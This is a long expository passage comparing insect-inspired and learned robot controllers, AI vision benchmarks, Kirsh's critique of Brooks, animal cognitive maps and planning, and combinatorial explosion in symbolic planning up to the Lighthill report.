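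In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated animals with different brains for 600 generations on a food-search task. Those with randomly rewired brains ended up fitter than those with a simplified fly brain. Rewiring had created shortcuts that sent more than 10 percent of the smell sensors' output straight to the neurons that control movement, compared with 0.012 percent in the fly. Adding shortcuts to the fly brain made it fitter too. When Park rewired only the interior and kept the connections from the sensors and to the movement neurons, the two groups did about equally well on average. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, rewiring made performance worse, but it also changed the paths into and out of the network, so it is unclear whether the fly's advantage there came from those paths or from the wiring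 in between.

The unmeasured properties of neurons can even reverse a result. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, examined a model in which the mushroom body learns whether odours are good or bad. The real wiring beat a shuffled version by 9 percentage points when each network was tuned for its own best performance. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from real flies, the real wiring lost by 9 points. At the most realistic setting, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all, so the model is inadequate. Other results were more robust. For example, the ring of compass cells needed its real layout to hold a heading however Liu tuned the model, so the exact wiring does matter for some circuits.

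Researchers have also used fly wiring in simulated robots, though the evidence that it helps is weaker. In *FlyCNS*, Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026) gave each leg of a four-legged robot its own controller and limited how many messages the legs could exchange with a central coordinator. A fly connectome has a 55 to 45 split between upward and downward pathways, and they used training to push the robot's messages towards the same split. With the tightest limit, the robot scored 0.88 out of 1 for following commands, while two methods without the fly statistic scored 0.55 and 0.44 in the main test. But the trained robot sent only 44 percent of its messages upward, almost the reverse of the fly's split, and the team did not test any other split, so the improvement may have had little to do with fly wiring.

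Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, tested a network whose units are named after fly neurons. It controlled a simulated humanoid robot and completed 61 of 63 walks over slopes, stairs and rough ground. A comparison controller that received the exact height of the terrain completed 62. The result is not evidence that fly wiring helps, because Guan and colleagues had no record of how the network's connections related to a real fly's and no rewired version to compare it with. They found that the robot walked without using its depth camera and depended on an internal state that carried over from one moment to the next. When they erased this state before every step of the computation, the robot failed within 1.3 seconds in all 21 trials.

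Results for navigation are mixed. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) describes a navigation network with the topology of a fly's brain that performed especially well with flickering light, unfamiliar textures and a complete loss of vision. A standard vision network performed better when only the left eye failed.

### Learned controllers without a fly

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a conventional controller without any fly statistic scored 0.93 for following commands when it had access to the whole body at once. No version with the fly statistic did better. At most, the statistic helped when communication was scarce, and the robot learned to walk through reinforcement learning.

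That learning took about 206 million simulated time steps, equivalent to 48 days of walking at 50 time steps a second. After training, the controller turns the latest sensor readings into commands for the joints and, like Brooks's robot Allen, never compares possible sequences of actions. A symbolic planner has to search again for each new problem, whereas a learned controller does most of its computation during training. However, that training has to cover the situations the controller will meet.

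Drone racing demands much faster reactions. Pilots fly through a series of gates at high speed, and in recent years autonomous drones have beaten human world champions. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a winning drone that used a single camera and a controller developed with reinforcement learning. Many racing drones first estimate their position and speed, then calculate how to fly. *SkyDreamer* (2025), from Delft University of Technology, describes a drone that skips the explicit estimate. A trained network converts processed camera images directly into low-level motor commands, and the real drone has flown manoeuvres such as an inverted loop without outside help.

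SkyDreamer's network, however, receives masks instead of the original images. Masks are simplified images that mark which parts of the view belong to a gate. People had therefore already decided that only the gates in the scene matter, which is the kind of abstraction that Brooks accused symbolic AI researchers of doing by hand. The masks are often poor, so the network still has to deal with messy information.

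Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, trained a drone-racing controller on unprocessed camera images. It learned to point the camera towards the gates, where there is more to see, without being rewarded for looking in any particular direction. The controller learned some of the abstraction itself, since it had to discover which parts of the image were useful. The goal of getting round the track still came from the reward.

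Both systems use model-based reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to predict the result of an action and the controller practises on these predictions. They depart from Brooks's rule that the world is its own best model. But the model consists of learned patterns of numbers, with no list of facts about gates and no symbolic search for a route. Like an insect's home vector, it is a representation but not a symbolic plan.

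Small drones have also followed routes in a way that resembles insect navigation. The drone stores a few camera views along its route and estimates its own movement to get from one to the next. It corrects the errors that build up in that estimate by comparing the stored view with what it sees. This method lets the drone return along a known route, but not navigate to a place it has never visited.

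A racing drone has only one task, but a household robot has to follow instructions. Developers increasingly use vision-language-action models for this. They take a network trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work, until it can turn a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements. For longer jobs, some developers add an upper layer that breaks the job into steps and describes each one in words for the lower layer to carry out. Brooks refused to put a planner on top of his reactive layers, but these designs come close to doing so. Unlike Shakey's planner, the upper layer learned from examples how to propose steps, so nobody had to write out the conditions and effects of every action.

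### Where does Moravec's paradox stand?

Learning from examples has made perception much easier for machines, but it is still where many AI models make their simplest mistakes.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. But Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all four versions right four times in a row, and those five models averaged 86 percent.

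Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. An AI model classified the errors, and a second one found almost the same share, 72 percent. Images appeared in 58 percent of the questions, which only partly explains why these errors were so common.

People and models also found different questions hard:

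| Type of question | People's accuracy | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 84% | 83% |
| Mathematics and following exact procedures | 76% | 98% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so the 84 and 83 percent are not evidence that people and models see equally well. Only the order of the categories can be compared between the columns. Vision was the easiest category for people and the hardest for the models, which is the pattern Moravec described in 1988.

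These results make models look worse than they would on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed and at least three of four people had answered correctly. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has a similar bias, because it consists of questions about images that three people all answered correctly and that are still difficult for current models. Such tests show that simple perceptual failures exist, but not how often a user would encounter them. Selection is less likely to explain why vision came last in Kelly and colleagues' results, since they required a model failure for questions in every category.

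Extra reasoning did little to improve vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its reliability fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on the mathematical questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on the vision questions. More reasoning may not help a model that has misread which way an arrow points.

The gap has almost closed in the strongest model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 90 percent reliable on vision and 89 percent on reasoning and language, but 98 percent on mathematics and exact procedures. Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier model from Anthropic, scored 31 percent on vision and 82 percent on reasoning and language. This is good evidence that machines can learn vision, and that Moravec's paradox described the methods of his time more than a permanent limit.

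Questions about still pictures cover only the perceptual half of the paradox. Moravec also said that machines lacked the mobility of a one-year-old. A drone can now outfly a champion on a course marked with gates it has trained to recognise, but a one-year-old can crawl around a room that nobody has prepared and pick up things she has never seen before.

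## What is out of reach without concepts and plans?

When a robot races through gates or collects drink cans, the right move depends mostly on what its sensors detect at that moment. Brooks thought that nearly all intelligent behaviour is like this. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply published alongside Brooks's "Intelligence without representation", Kirsh (1991) asks whether 97 percent of human activity is "concept-free", controlled by mechanisms that people share with insects.

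Kirsh asks about concepts because the word "representation" is too loose for this dispute. Brooks's robots contain many wires whose signals vary with things in the world, and some definitions count these signals as representations. A creature with a concept can use it in new combinations, such as thinking of a pen on a roof. It can also pick out something that different objects have in common, so someone with the concept "red" knows that apples and paint can both be red. A vision system that marks edges in an image represents them, but it has no concept of an edge because it can use the information only at that stage of processing. Kirsh thinks that chimpanzees have concepts, that dogs may have the beginnings of them, and that praying mantises have none.

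### What the present situation can control

Kirsh concedes much of Brooks's position, using jigsaw puzzles as an example. A player can find out whether a piece fits a gap by looking closely at a few corners or by trying it. A correctly placed piece never stops another from fitting, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. Jigsaws are "perceptually hard but intellectually simple". They still require more than reflexes, because a player may notice different things on the same board depending on which gap she wants to fill.

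Kirsh calls such behaviour situation-determined. It works if the creature can perceive enough cues from where it is, and if moves that look sensible now don't have irreversible bad effects later. Walking, juggling and tying shoelaces meet these conditions. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that often don't:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour the creature has to predict
- preparing for dangers or events that it cannot yet sense
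- using information that doesn't come from its own point of view, such as a recipe or a piece of advice
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activities, including much of language

When a host makes tea for visitors, the situation in front of him determines some of his actions but not others. To pour and stir, he needs only the cup and the pot. But if there are six visitors in the parlour, nothing in the kitchen shows how many cups to put out, so he has to remember the number. Suppose he then puts the plate of biscuits in the middle of the tray because there is space there. The teapot now fits only at the edge, where it will tip over on the steps to the parlour. Unlike a jigsaw piece, the plate can fit and still be in the wrong place, depending on what else has to go on the tray and which route the host will take. He can unload the tray and start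 again, but only if he sees the problem before he reaches the steps.

Brooks could object that there is usually no time for such thinking. Kirsh answers that people choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds when they speak. Nobody knew how people do this, but concepts must be involved, so using concepts can be fast.

### Perception, learning and control

Brooks's approach relies on a world in which a creature that makes a bad move can go back and try again. Kirsh points out that going back requires the creature to recognise where it has been. A rock looks different from the north than from the south, so a stored picture of one side won't help a creature that returns from the other. Kirsh thinks that unless the creature can leave a scent, it needs a record that doesn't depend on its viewpoint.

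Bees suggest a less demanding solution. They make short learning flights around the hive before they forage farther away. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* describes a robot that does the same. At each point of the flight, it uses path integration to estimate the direction and distance home, and it trains a small neural network to produce these estimates from the camera image. Afterwards it can find home by sight from anywhere in the surrounding area. The robot has a representation, but no concept of home that it could use for anything else. Kirsh's argument about perception therefore supports the need for representations more strongly than the need for concepts, and Kirsh himself says that a stored model of a shape is not a concept.

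Kirsh's argument about learning concerns a robot that picks up Coke cans. If its hand responds to a red streak and a shiny round surface, it will ignore a coffee cup. An engineer can add a layer for cups and another for jugs, but the robot will still fail with the next object. The can and the cup share few details and are similar only in more abstract ways, such as being rigid and narrow enough to grasp. Robots that learn from many examples can now pick up objects they have never seen. They seem to do this by forming abstract representations of this kind, which supports Kirsh's argument, although no designer has to work out the categories for them.

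Kirsh illustrates the problem of control with a household robot that has to choose a midnight snack. A robot built on Brooks's principles might open the refrigerator and let its strongest current need decide, taking a drink if it is more thirsty than hungry. This method fails when taste, diet and appearance also matter, because they have no fixed order of importance. The robot also can't turn down a nasty breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch, because to compare the two meals it would have to represent one that is absent.

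Recovering from failure raises a similar difficulty. A radio repairman whose standard fixes don't work reasons about what could be causing the fault. A robot without a model of the radio has only the fallbacks its designer gave it. The designer could in principle provide a fallback for every possible fault, but this would take a vast number of fallbacks, and the designer would need concepts to work them out.

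Several of these arguments show only that it is hard to see how a creature could manage otherwise, which is weaker than a proof. Kirsh acknowledges in the abstract that concepts may only make some processes "computationally simpler", which would still be an important advantage for a creature with a small brain and little time.

### Brooks's answer

Brooks's best available reply is Toto, the map-building robot. Toto could head for a landmark it could not sense, so its present situation did not fully determine what it did. Each place in the map also predicted which landmark should come next, and if a person activated several destinations, Toto went to the nearest. Brooks concludes that even expectations need no central control or symbols.

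Toto shows that Kirsh's second kind of activity doesn't always need concepts, at least where places are concerned. But Brooks accepts that his robots cannot create new search nodes as they run, so any search space has to be "quite bounded in size". Toto might find its way to the parlour, but someone would have to build it another network for loading the tea tray.

Brooks also doubts that people reason centrally. He cites a patient, TOB, who could talk about a dolphin's habitat and training when he saw a picture of one. When asked in words what a dolphin was, TOB thought it was a fish or a bird, though he didn't have this problem with wheelbarrows. After surgeons separate a patient's brain hemispheres, the half that lacks some piece of information tends to invent an explanation and sincerely believe it. People may therefore be wrong about how they think.

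This evidence counts against a single store of knowledge, but Kirsh's argument doesn't require one. He allows that a system could have concepts without containing anything that looks like a sentence. The remaining question is how freely a decentralised system can recombine its knowledge, and researchers can investigate this in animals.

### Do bees have a map?

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* gives a minimum definition that most researchers accept: the animal represents several locations in one coordinate system and can work out a path between any two points. Such a map would matter to Kirsh's argument because he associates concepts with a view of the world that doesn't shift as the creature moves. According to Dhein (2023), the idea has broad support in research on mammals but remains disputed for insects.

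*The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes a 2005 experiment in which the neurobiologist Randolf Menzel and his colleagues fitted honeybees with small transponders and tracked them by radar. The researchers caught bees that knew the area as they were about to fly home from a feeder several hundred metres from the hive, carried them elsewhere in a dark box and released them. The bees first flew in the direction and for the distance that would have taken them home from the feeder. They then searched in loops, and finally flew straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive, although they could see neither when they set off. Menzel's group concluded that the bees had located themselves on a map.

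Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built a simulated insect that behaves much the same way without a cognitive map. It has a path integrator and separate memories, each of which pairs a landmark with a direction to travel. A memory works only when the insect is in the right state, such as heading home. After its release, the simulated bee follows its path integrator until the home vector reaches zero, then searches at random. When it meets a familiar landmark, it travels in the direction stored with that landmark, which leads to the hive or to another landmark.

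The same model takes shortcuts between feeders by comparing its current position with the stored position of the target feeder, much as the bee circuit of Le Moël and colleagues does. It uses only that one long-term memory, so it doesn't need to combine two. The bees that flew to the feeder first are harder to explain. Cruse and Wehner have to assume that these bees alternate between the states for flying out and flying home, and they admit they don't know why the outward state would be active at all.

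Desert ants provide a direct test. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, trained ants to visit two feeders at the ends of separate channels, 4.5 and 5.7 metres from the nest and 45 degrees apart. The walls hid the landscape but left a strip of sky visible. When an ant found the first feeder missing, it could enter a new channel and go either way, with one direction leading towards the second feeder. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on the side of the second feeder. Among 17 ants that had visited only one feeder, the split was eight to nine.

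The ants' mistakes are even more informative. Seeing only a narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's compass predictably, depending on the time of day. The ants concentrated their search closer to where this error would place the second feeder than to its real location, as path integration would lead them to do, and they had no landmark to help them. Many researchers had treated new shortcuts as the mark of a cognitive map, but *Navigating space and the developing mind* argues that shortcuts never proved that an animal had such a map, even in the case of Tolman's rats.

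Cheeseman, Millar, Menzel and colleagues (2014) tested the landmark explanation in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*. Bees get compass directions from the sun, and use their internal clocks to correct for its movement. The team anaesthetised bees for six hours, which set back these clocks. If a bee has learned to fly north-east from a landmark, a wrong clock will make it fly in some other direction. The treated bees did set off at an angle about 62 degrees different from that of untreated bees. But after they discovered the mistake, 19 of 24 reached the hive, compared with 11 of 13 untreated bees, and they took about as long as the untreated bees did.

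This is good evidence that the final flight did not depend on directions tied to the sun, though the groups were small. The data favour "no difference" by about 3.5 to 1 over the hypothesis that the treatment could have had any effect up to a devastating one. They barely distinguish "no difference" from the hypothesis that the treatment lowered the success rate by at most 20 percent.

In *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, thirteen critics (Cheung, Collett and colleagues, 2014) replied that the study had left out another explanation, since an insect can find a direction by matching views, without a compass or a map. It compares what it sees with a remembered panorama and turns until the difference is smallest. The critics reconstructed the skyline at two release points and compared it, every two degrees, with the view from the feeder towards the hive. At both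 points, the best match was close to the true direction of the hive. They also suggested that the anaesthetic may have erased the home vector instead of shifting the clock, since at least eight of the 24 treated bees first flew towards the feeder.

Both release points in the reconstruction come from a second experiment, in which a row of bushes was easy to see. In the main experiment, the skyline rose no more than two degrees, which is about the limit of a bee's vision. Bees matching views there would have to rely on patterns on the ground, which the critics didn't model. Their explanation is possible for the main experiment, but they haven't shown that it works there. Fred Dyer, who signed the letter, told Scientific American that the study gave good evidence against adding up sun-based vectors but had not convinced him that bees have a map.

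Later work has brought the two sides closer. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, Menzel (2023) proposes that bees remember pictures of the landscape together with compass directions, and that these memories form a network of places. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that walking bumblebees can keep several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place. An insect with many such vectors could behave much as if it had a map, even without a unified coordinate system.

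The strongest remaining evidence for something map-like comes from the waggle dance, with which a returning bee signals the direction and distance of food. *Navigation outside of the box* reports that bees that had followed a dance took shortcuts between the place it indicated and a feeder they already knew. How often they did so depended on the distances and angles involved. By contrast, *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers* reports that a simple rule for learning routes reproduces how bumblebees travel between flowers, and that trained bees kept returning to a spot after the flower was gone.

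A full cognitive map would give bees one of the abilities Kirsh had in mind, a view of space independent of their own position, but they would still be combining places with places. Other experiments come closer to concepts. In *Honey Bees Can Use Sequence Learning to Predict Rewards*, Kheradmand, Richardson-Ramos and colleagues (2025) trained bees on a sequence in which a visual cue that had no reward on one visit would have one on the next, and the bees anticipated this more often than chance. *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees* reports that bumblebees can match things by their relation to one another, and cites earlier work in which bees learned "sameness" across colours, smells and sizes. The bumblebees were wild, so the researchers could not control what the bees had learned before. Still, finding a common property in different situations is half of Kirsh's definition of a concept.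 There is much less evidence in insects for the other half, free recombination.

### Spiders, rats and birds that seem to look ahead

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders and often approach them by a roundabout route. *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators* (Cross and Jackson, 2016) reports tests of 15 species of *Portia* and its relatives. Each spider started on a tower from which it could see two boxes, one of them containing prey. Water, which the spiders avoid, surrounded the tower's platform, so they had to take one of two winding walkways. After climbing down they could no longer see the prey, and some had to pass the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one. Spiders of all 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

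A spider may be able to do this without imagining either journey. Tarsitano and Andrew (1999), in *Scanning and Route Selection in the Jumping Spider Portia labiata*, recorded where spiders looked before they set off. The spiders came to look more at a route without a gap than at one with a gap. A spider could choose correctly by following a few rules: follow a path with its eyes, turn them back at a gap, and later walk towards the part of the path where they settled. It would then be solving the problem by looking, much as a jigsaw player does. But it has to remember the result after the prey is out of sight, so the choice is not purely situation-determined.

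Researchers can observe something like a route in a rat's brain before the rat takes it. Place cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fire when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal Place-Cell Sequences Depict Future Paths to Remembered Goals*, recorded up to 250 hippocampal neurons at once while rats searched for food in an arena with 36 wells. From trial to trial, the food alternated between a "home" well, which changed each day, and an unpredictable well.

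When a rat paused before returning to its home well, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path across the arena. These paths tended to lead from the rat's position to the well, and they predicted where it went next, even when it had not previously reached that well from the same starting point. A stored habit cannot easily explain this, because the combination of start and goal was new.

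However, brain activity can predict a rat's journey without being what the rat uses to choose it. Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal Replay Reflects Specific Past Experiences Rather Than a Plan for Subsequent Choice*, tested rats in a maze with several arms and a reward that moved. The sequences did not reliably represent the arm a rat was about to choose, and more often represented places where it had found rewards before or had not been for some time. The sequences may therefore maintain memories that other brain areas use for planning. The two tasks also differ, and a sequence could serve different purposes in each. Either way, a rat's brain can represent a path while the rat is standing still, which an insect's home vector doesn't do.

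Experiments with ravens test planning over much longer periods. In *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught ravens to open a box of food with a stone. They later showed the birds the box without the stone, then took the box away. An hour afterwards, in a different place, they let the ravens choose one object from a tray that held the stone and several useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes later. The ravens chose the stone in roughly four-fifths of the trials. They did similarly well with a token they could exchange for food, and when the delay was 17 hours.

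Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf (2017), in *Flexible Planning in Ravens?*, objected that the birds had already used the stone to get food many times during training. A raven might choose it because it had become valuable, without anticipating the box's return. Lind (2018), in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?*, showed that such learning is enough in principle to explain the main results, by reproducing them with a simulated learner that attached value to whatever had led to food.

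*New Caledonian Crows Plan for Specific Future Tool Use* (Boeckle et al., 2020) reports an experiment that partly answers this objection. Different devices needed different tools. A crow saw one device, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool for the device they had seen and left tools that had been useful on other occasions. The tools' general value can't explain this, because the right choice changed with the device. Seeing a device might still have reminded the crow of the matching tool, without any expectation about the future, but even then the choice depended on a device that was no longer there.

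### Is some thought made of symbols?

These animals represent absent things, but the evidence says little about the form of their representations. The language-of-thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor developed in the 1970s, holds that at least some thinking uses mental symbols that combine like words in a sentence. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The Best Game in Town*, defend it with six properties that they expect to occur together. For the thought that a black cat is chasing a dog, they are roughly these:

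1. The thought has separate parts, such as one for "black" and one for "cat".
2. The part for "cat" is the same whether the cat is chasing or fleeing.
3. The parts have a structure in which one thing is said of another.
4. The thought can combine with logical terms such as "not" and "or".
5. It can contribute to reasoning about any subject.
6. "Cat" covers cats in general, whether the thinker sees them or hears them.

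Some of their evidence comes from human vision, which might seem the least sentence-like part of the mind. People keep track of a moving object even when its appearance changes. If a picture of a whistle appears briefly in a box and the box then moves, people recognise the sound of a whistle faster when it comes from that box than from another. They have therefore stored something about the object that is more abstract than its image.

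They also point to animals that seem to reason with "or" and "not". Ferrigno, Huang and Cantlon (2021), in *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys*, gave baboons a task with four cups. The experimenter hid one treat in the first pair of cups and one in the second, then showed that a cup in the first pair was empty. The other cup in that pair therefore had to contain a treat, while each cup in the second pair had a 50 percent chance. The baboons tended to choose the certain one. But an animal could also do this without a symbol for "or", by keeping track of how likely each cup is to hold food and raising one estimate when another falls to zero.

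Dehaene and colleagues (2022), in *Symbols and Mental Programs*, agree that human thought is symbolic but suspect that other species lack this ability. They propose that people compress what they see into short mental programs. A square, for example, is "draw a line, turn 90 degrees, and do this four times", while an irregular four-sided shape needs a longer description. If so, people should find regular shapes easier to handle. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2021) asked people to find the odd shape among six. Participants made fewer errors when the other five were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. French adults, young children and Himba adults with little schooling all showed this pattern. Baboons learned the task but did not show it. A standard image-recognition network predicted the baboons' errors well, while a model with symbolic properties such as right angles and parallel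 sides fitted the people better.

Critics of the symbolic view reply that networks can learn this behavior without built-in symbols. *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Campbell et al., 2024) reports that larger networks trained on far more images show a human-like preference for regular shapes. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-learning Neural Network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained an ordinary network on a long series of small artificial languages. It learned to combine invented words in new instructions about as well as people did.

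A defender can answer that such a network has learned to implement a language of thought, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. That may be true, but the hypothesis is then of little use for building a thinking machine. Kirsh's position is easier to defend because he requires only that the system can recombine what it knows, by whatever means.

### From insects to human thought

Kirsh has another explanation for the late arrival of language and reason, which Brooks took as a sign that they are fairly simple. Once people could speak, they could point out precise and abstract facts to one another and pass on what they had learned. Culture spreads abilities much faster than genes do. Humans would then have developed quickly because each generation started with the knowledge of earlier ones, even if the ability to use concepts was hard to evolve.

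The figure of 97 percent also depends on what one counts. A woman driving home spends nearly all the time steering, braking and watching the road, and perhaps two seconds deciding whether to take the highway. Measured in seconds, her journey is almost entirely concept-free, but that decision determines her route. Kirsh adds that a world with language and social rules contains a far greater variety of tasks than an insect's world, so counting tasks would give a lower figure than counting hours.

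The success of insects and Brooks's robots therefore doesn't show that the same methods lead to general reasoning. Adding layers or vectors has produced good walking and navigation, but nobody has extended these methods to problems like the tea tray, where the right move depends on a new combination of things that aren't present. Evidence from rats gives some support to the idea that planning grew out of navigation, since the same cells represent where a rat is and where it might go. If so, evolution may have reused the brain's mechanisms for movement in thought, but it would still have had to add a way to run them while the body stays still, and then to apply them to things other than places.

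Learning is a more promising link between perception and reasoning than Brooks's architecture. Similar networks can learn to recognise a cup, control a drone and, in the systems that solved open problems in 2026, do advanced mathematics. But the mathematical systems learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is already divided into concepts, and they usually work through a problem in words and formulas. So although these results show that one family of learning methods can cover both perception and reasoning, they don't show that a machine could learn to reason from an insect's experience alone.

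## Why does planning with symbols run into combinatorial explosion?

A host loading a tea tray has to think about steps and visitors he can't see, and about what to put on the tray first. A symbolic planner has to search for a sequence of actions that works. If it can choose among b actions at each step, there are bᵈ possible sequences of d steps. With 10 choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer checking a billion sequences a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all.

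Researchers picture the possible sequences of actions as a tree that starts from the present situation and splits into b branches at every step. If b is ten, the last level has about nine times as many nodes as all the earlier levels together, so searching one step further ahead takes far more work than all the search before it.

The formula also shows which remedies are worth having. For the 20-step problem, they compare as follows:

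| Remedy | Sequences to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years |
| A computer that is a thousand times faster | 10²⁰ | 3.2 years |
| A heuristic that rules out half the actions at every step | 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴ | 26 hours |
| Searching forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two meet | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20 seconds |
| Knowing three situations on the way, five steps apart | 4 × 10⁵ | less than a thousandth of a second |

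The last remedy is by far the best, but somebody has to know the three situations first.

Many sequences also lead to the same situation. A robot that opens the door and then empties its gripper ends up in the same situation as if it had emptied the gripper first. A planner that records every situation it has reached never has to explore one twice, so the number of situations limits its work, but that number can explode too.

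### Stacking blocks

*Blocks World*, by Slaney and Thiébaux, calls stacking blocks by far the most common example in planning research since the 1960s. Each block has a name and rests either on the table or on one other block, with at most one block directly on top of it. A robot arm moves one block at a time and can take only the top block of a tower. The table has room for all the blocks.

Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements. Six are towers of three, six consist of a tower of two with a single block beside it, and in one all three blocks stand separately. To count the arrangements of n blocks in k towers, write the blocks in a row, which can be done in n! ways, and cut the row in k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps. Then divide by k!, because the order of the towers on the table doesn't matter. The total is the sum of

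C(n − 1, k − 1) × n! / k!

over all values of k from 1 to n, where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the gaps.

| Blocks | Arrangements | Moves that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 6 |
| 5 | 501 | 10 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 20 |
| 20 | about 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 40 |

The last column comes from a simple method in which the planner puts every block on the table, then builds the required towers from the bottom up. Each block moves at most twice, so 2n moves are enough for any problem with n blocks, and the planner never has to search through the arrangements.

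A small improvement is to leave a block alone if it and everything beneath it are already in their final places. Every other block has to move at least once in any plan, and this method moves it at most twice, so the plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. Slaney and Thiebaux report in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* that programs using methods of this kind handle ten thousand blocks in a second, and that their plans are on average much closer to the shortest than the factor of two would suggest.

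Finding the shortest plan in the blocks world, where a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, is NP-hard. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* traces the hardness to the choice among several actions that each help with more than one goal. Planning researchers first looked for the difficulty in cases like Sussman's anomaly, their favourite puzzle. Block C is on top of A, with B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that deals with one goal at a time has to undo its own work. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B, and if it puts B on C first, A is trapped under both. A planner that builds from the bottom up needs only three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The paper confirms that the right algorithm handles such cases easily.

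Suppose block A is on block B, block C is on block D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Neither A nor C can go to its final place until the other has moved, so one of them has to be put on the table first. Here it doesn't matter which. In a larger problem, one block may belong to many such deadlocks, and moving it to the table may break several at once. The planner then has to find the smallest set of blocks that breaks every deadlock, and the value of moving one block depends on which others are moved. With thirty deadlocks and two ways to break each, there are more than a billion combinations.

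Slaney and Thiébaux have a program that finds shortest plans for up to about 150 blocks, even though that many blocks have more than 10²⁶⁰ arrangements. Similarly, a child can sort a pack of cards in a few minutes, although the pack has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. The size of a space is therefore a poor measure of how much work it takes to find an answer in it.

The third premise of the explosion argument is that a symbolic agent decides by searching through the combinations. The blocks planner counts against this premise, because it is entirely symbolic and doesn't search that way. But its method works only for blocks, and people who understood blocks had to think of it. A general agent would need good methods for tea trays, refrigerators and everything else.

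### The Lighthill report

The dependence on human insight was central to Lighthill's attack on early AI research. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding, so it asked Lighthill, a Cambridge professor known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) identified "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion" as one general cause of the field's disappointments.

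Lighthill used the term "combinatorial explosion" to mean that the number of ways to group the items in a machine's store of knowledge grows explosively as the store gets larger. He found this effect in several areas. In theorem proving, it quickly cancelled the benefit of faster computers. Programs could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. Terry Winograd's program could hold a slow conversation about blocks on an imaginary table, but Lighthill expected the explosion to prevent anyone from extending its methods to a much wider subject.

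Lighthill knew that heuristics could reduce the search, but he objected that people supplied them. A chess program of the time looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula its programmers had built from human experience. In his view, the intelligence came from the programmers, and the computer contributed speed. He thought well of specialised programs that contained a lot of knowledge about one subject, but a general-purpose problem solver seemed to him "as remote as ever".

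The council published the report with four replies. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years, and that learning how to express human knowledge as heuristics was a worthwhile scientific aim. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could cope with large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith", because nobody could know yet. But he admitted that there was no solution in sight for making a program create its own heuristics.

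Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mostly agreed with Lighthill, but he asked whether there are general principles for using heuristics, a question the report had hardly touched. His example of a heuristic was to go to London first when travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh, which is a guess based on knowledge of the railways and sometimes fails. Needham knew of one general principle, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about the search method now known as A*. For each place it has reached, A* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, and always continues from the place with the lowest total. If the estimates are never too high, the route it finds is a shortest one. Straight-line distance works for a road map, since no road is shorter than a straight line. Needham doubted that there were many more such principles to discover,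 but Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, listed several other general results about search.

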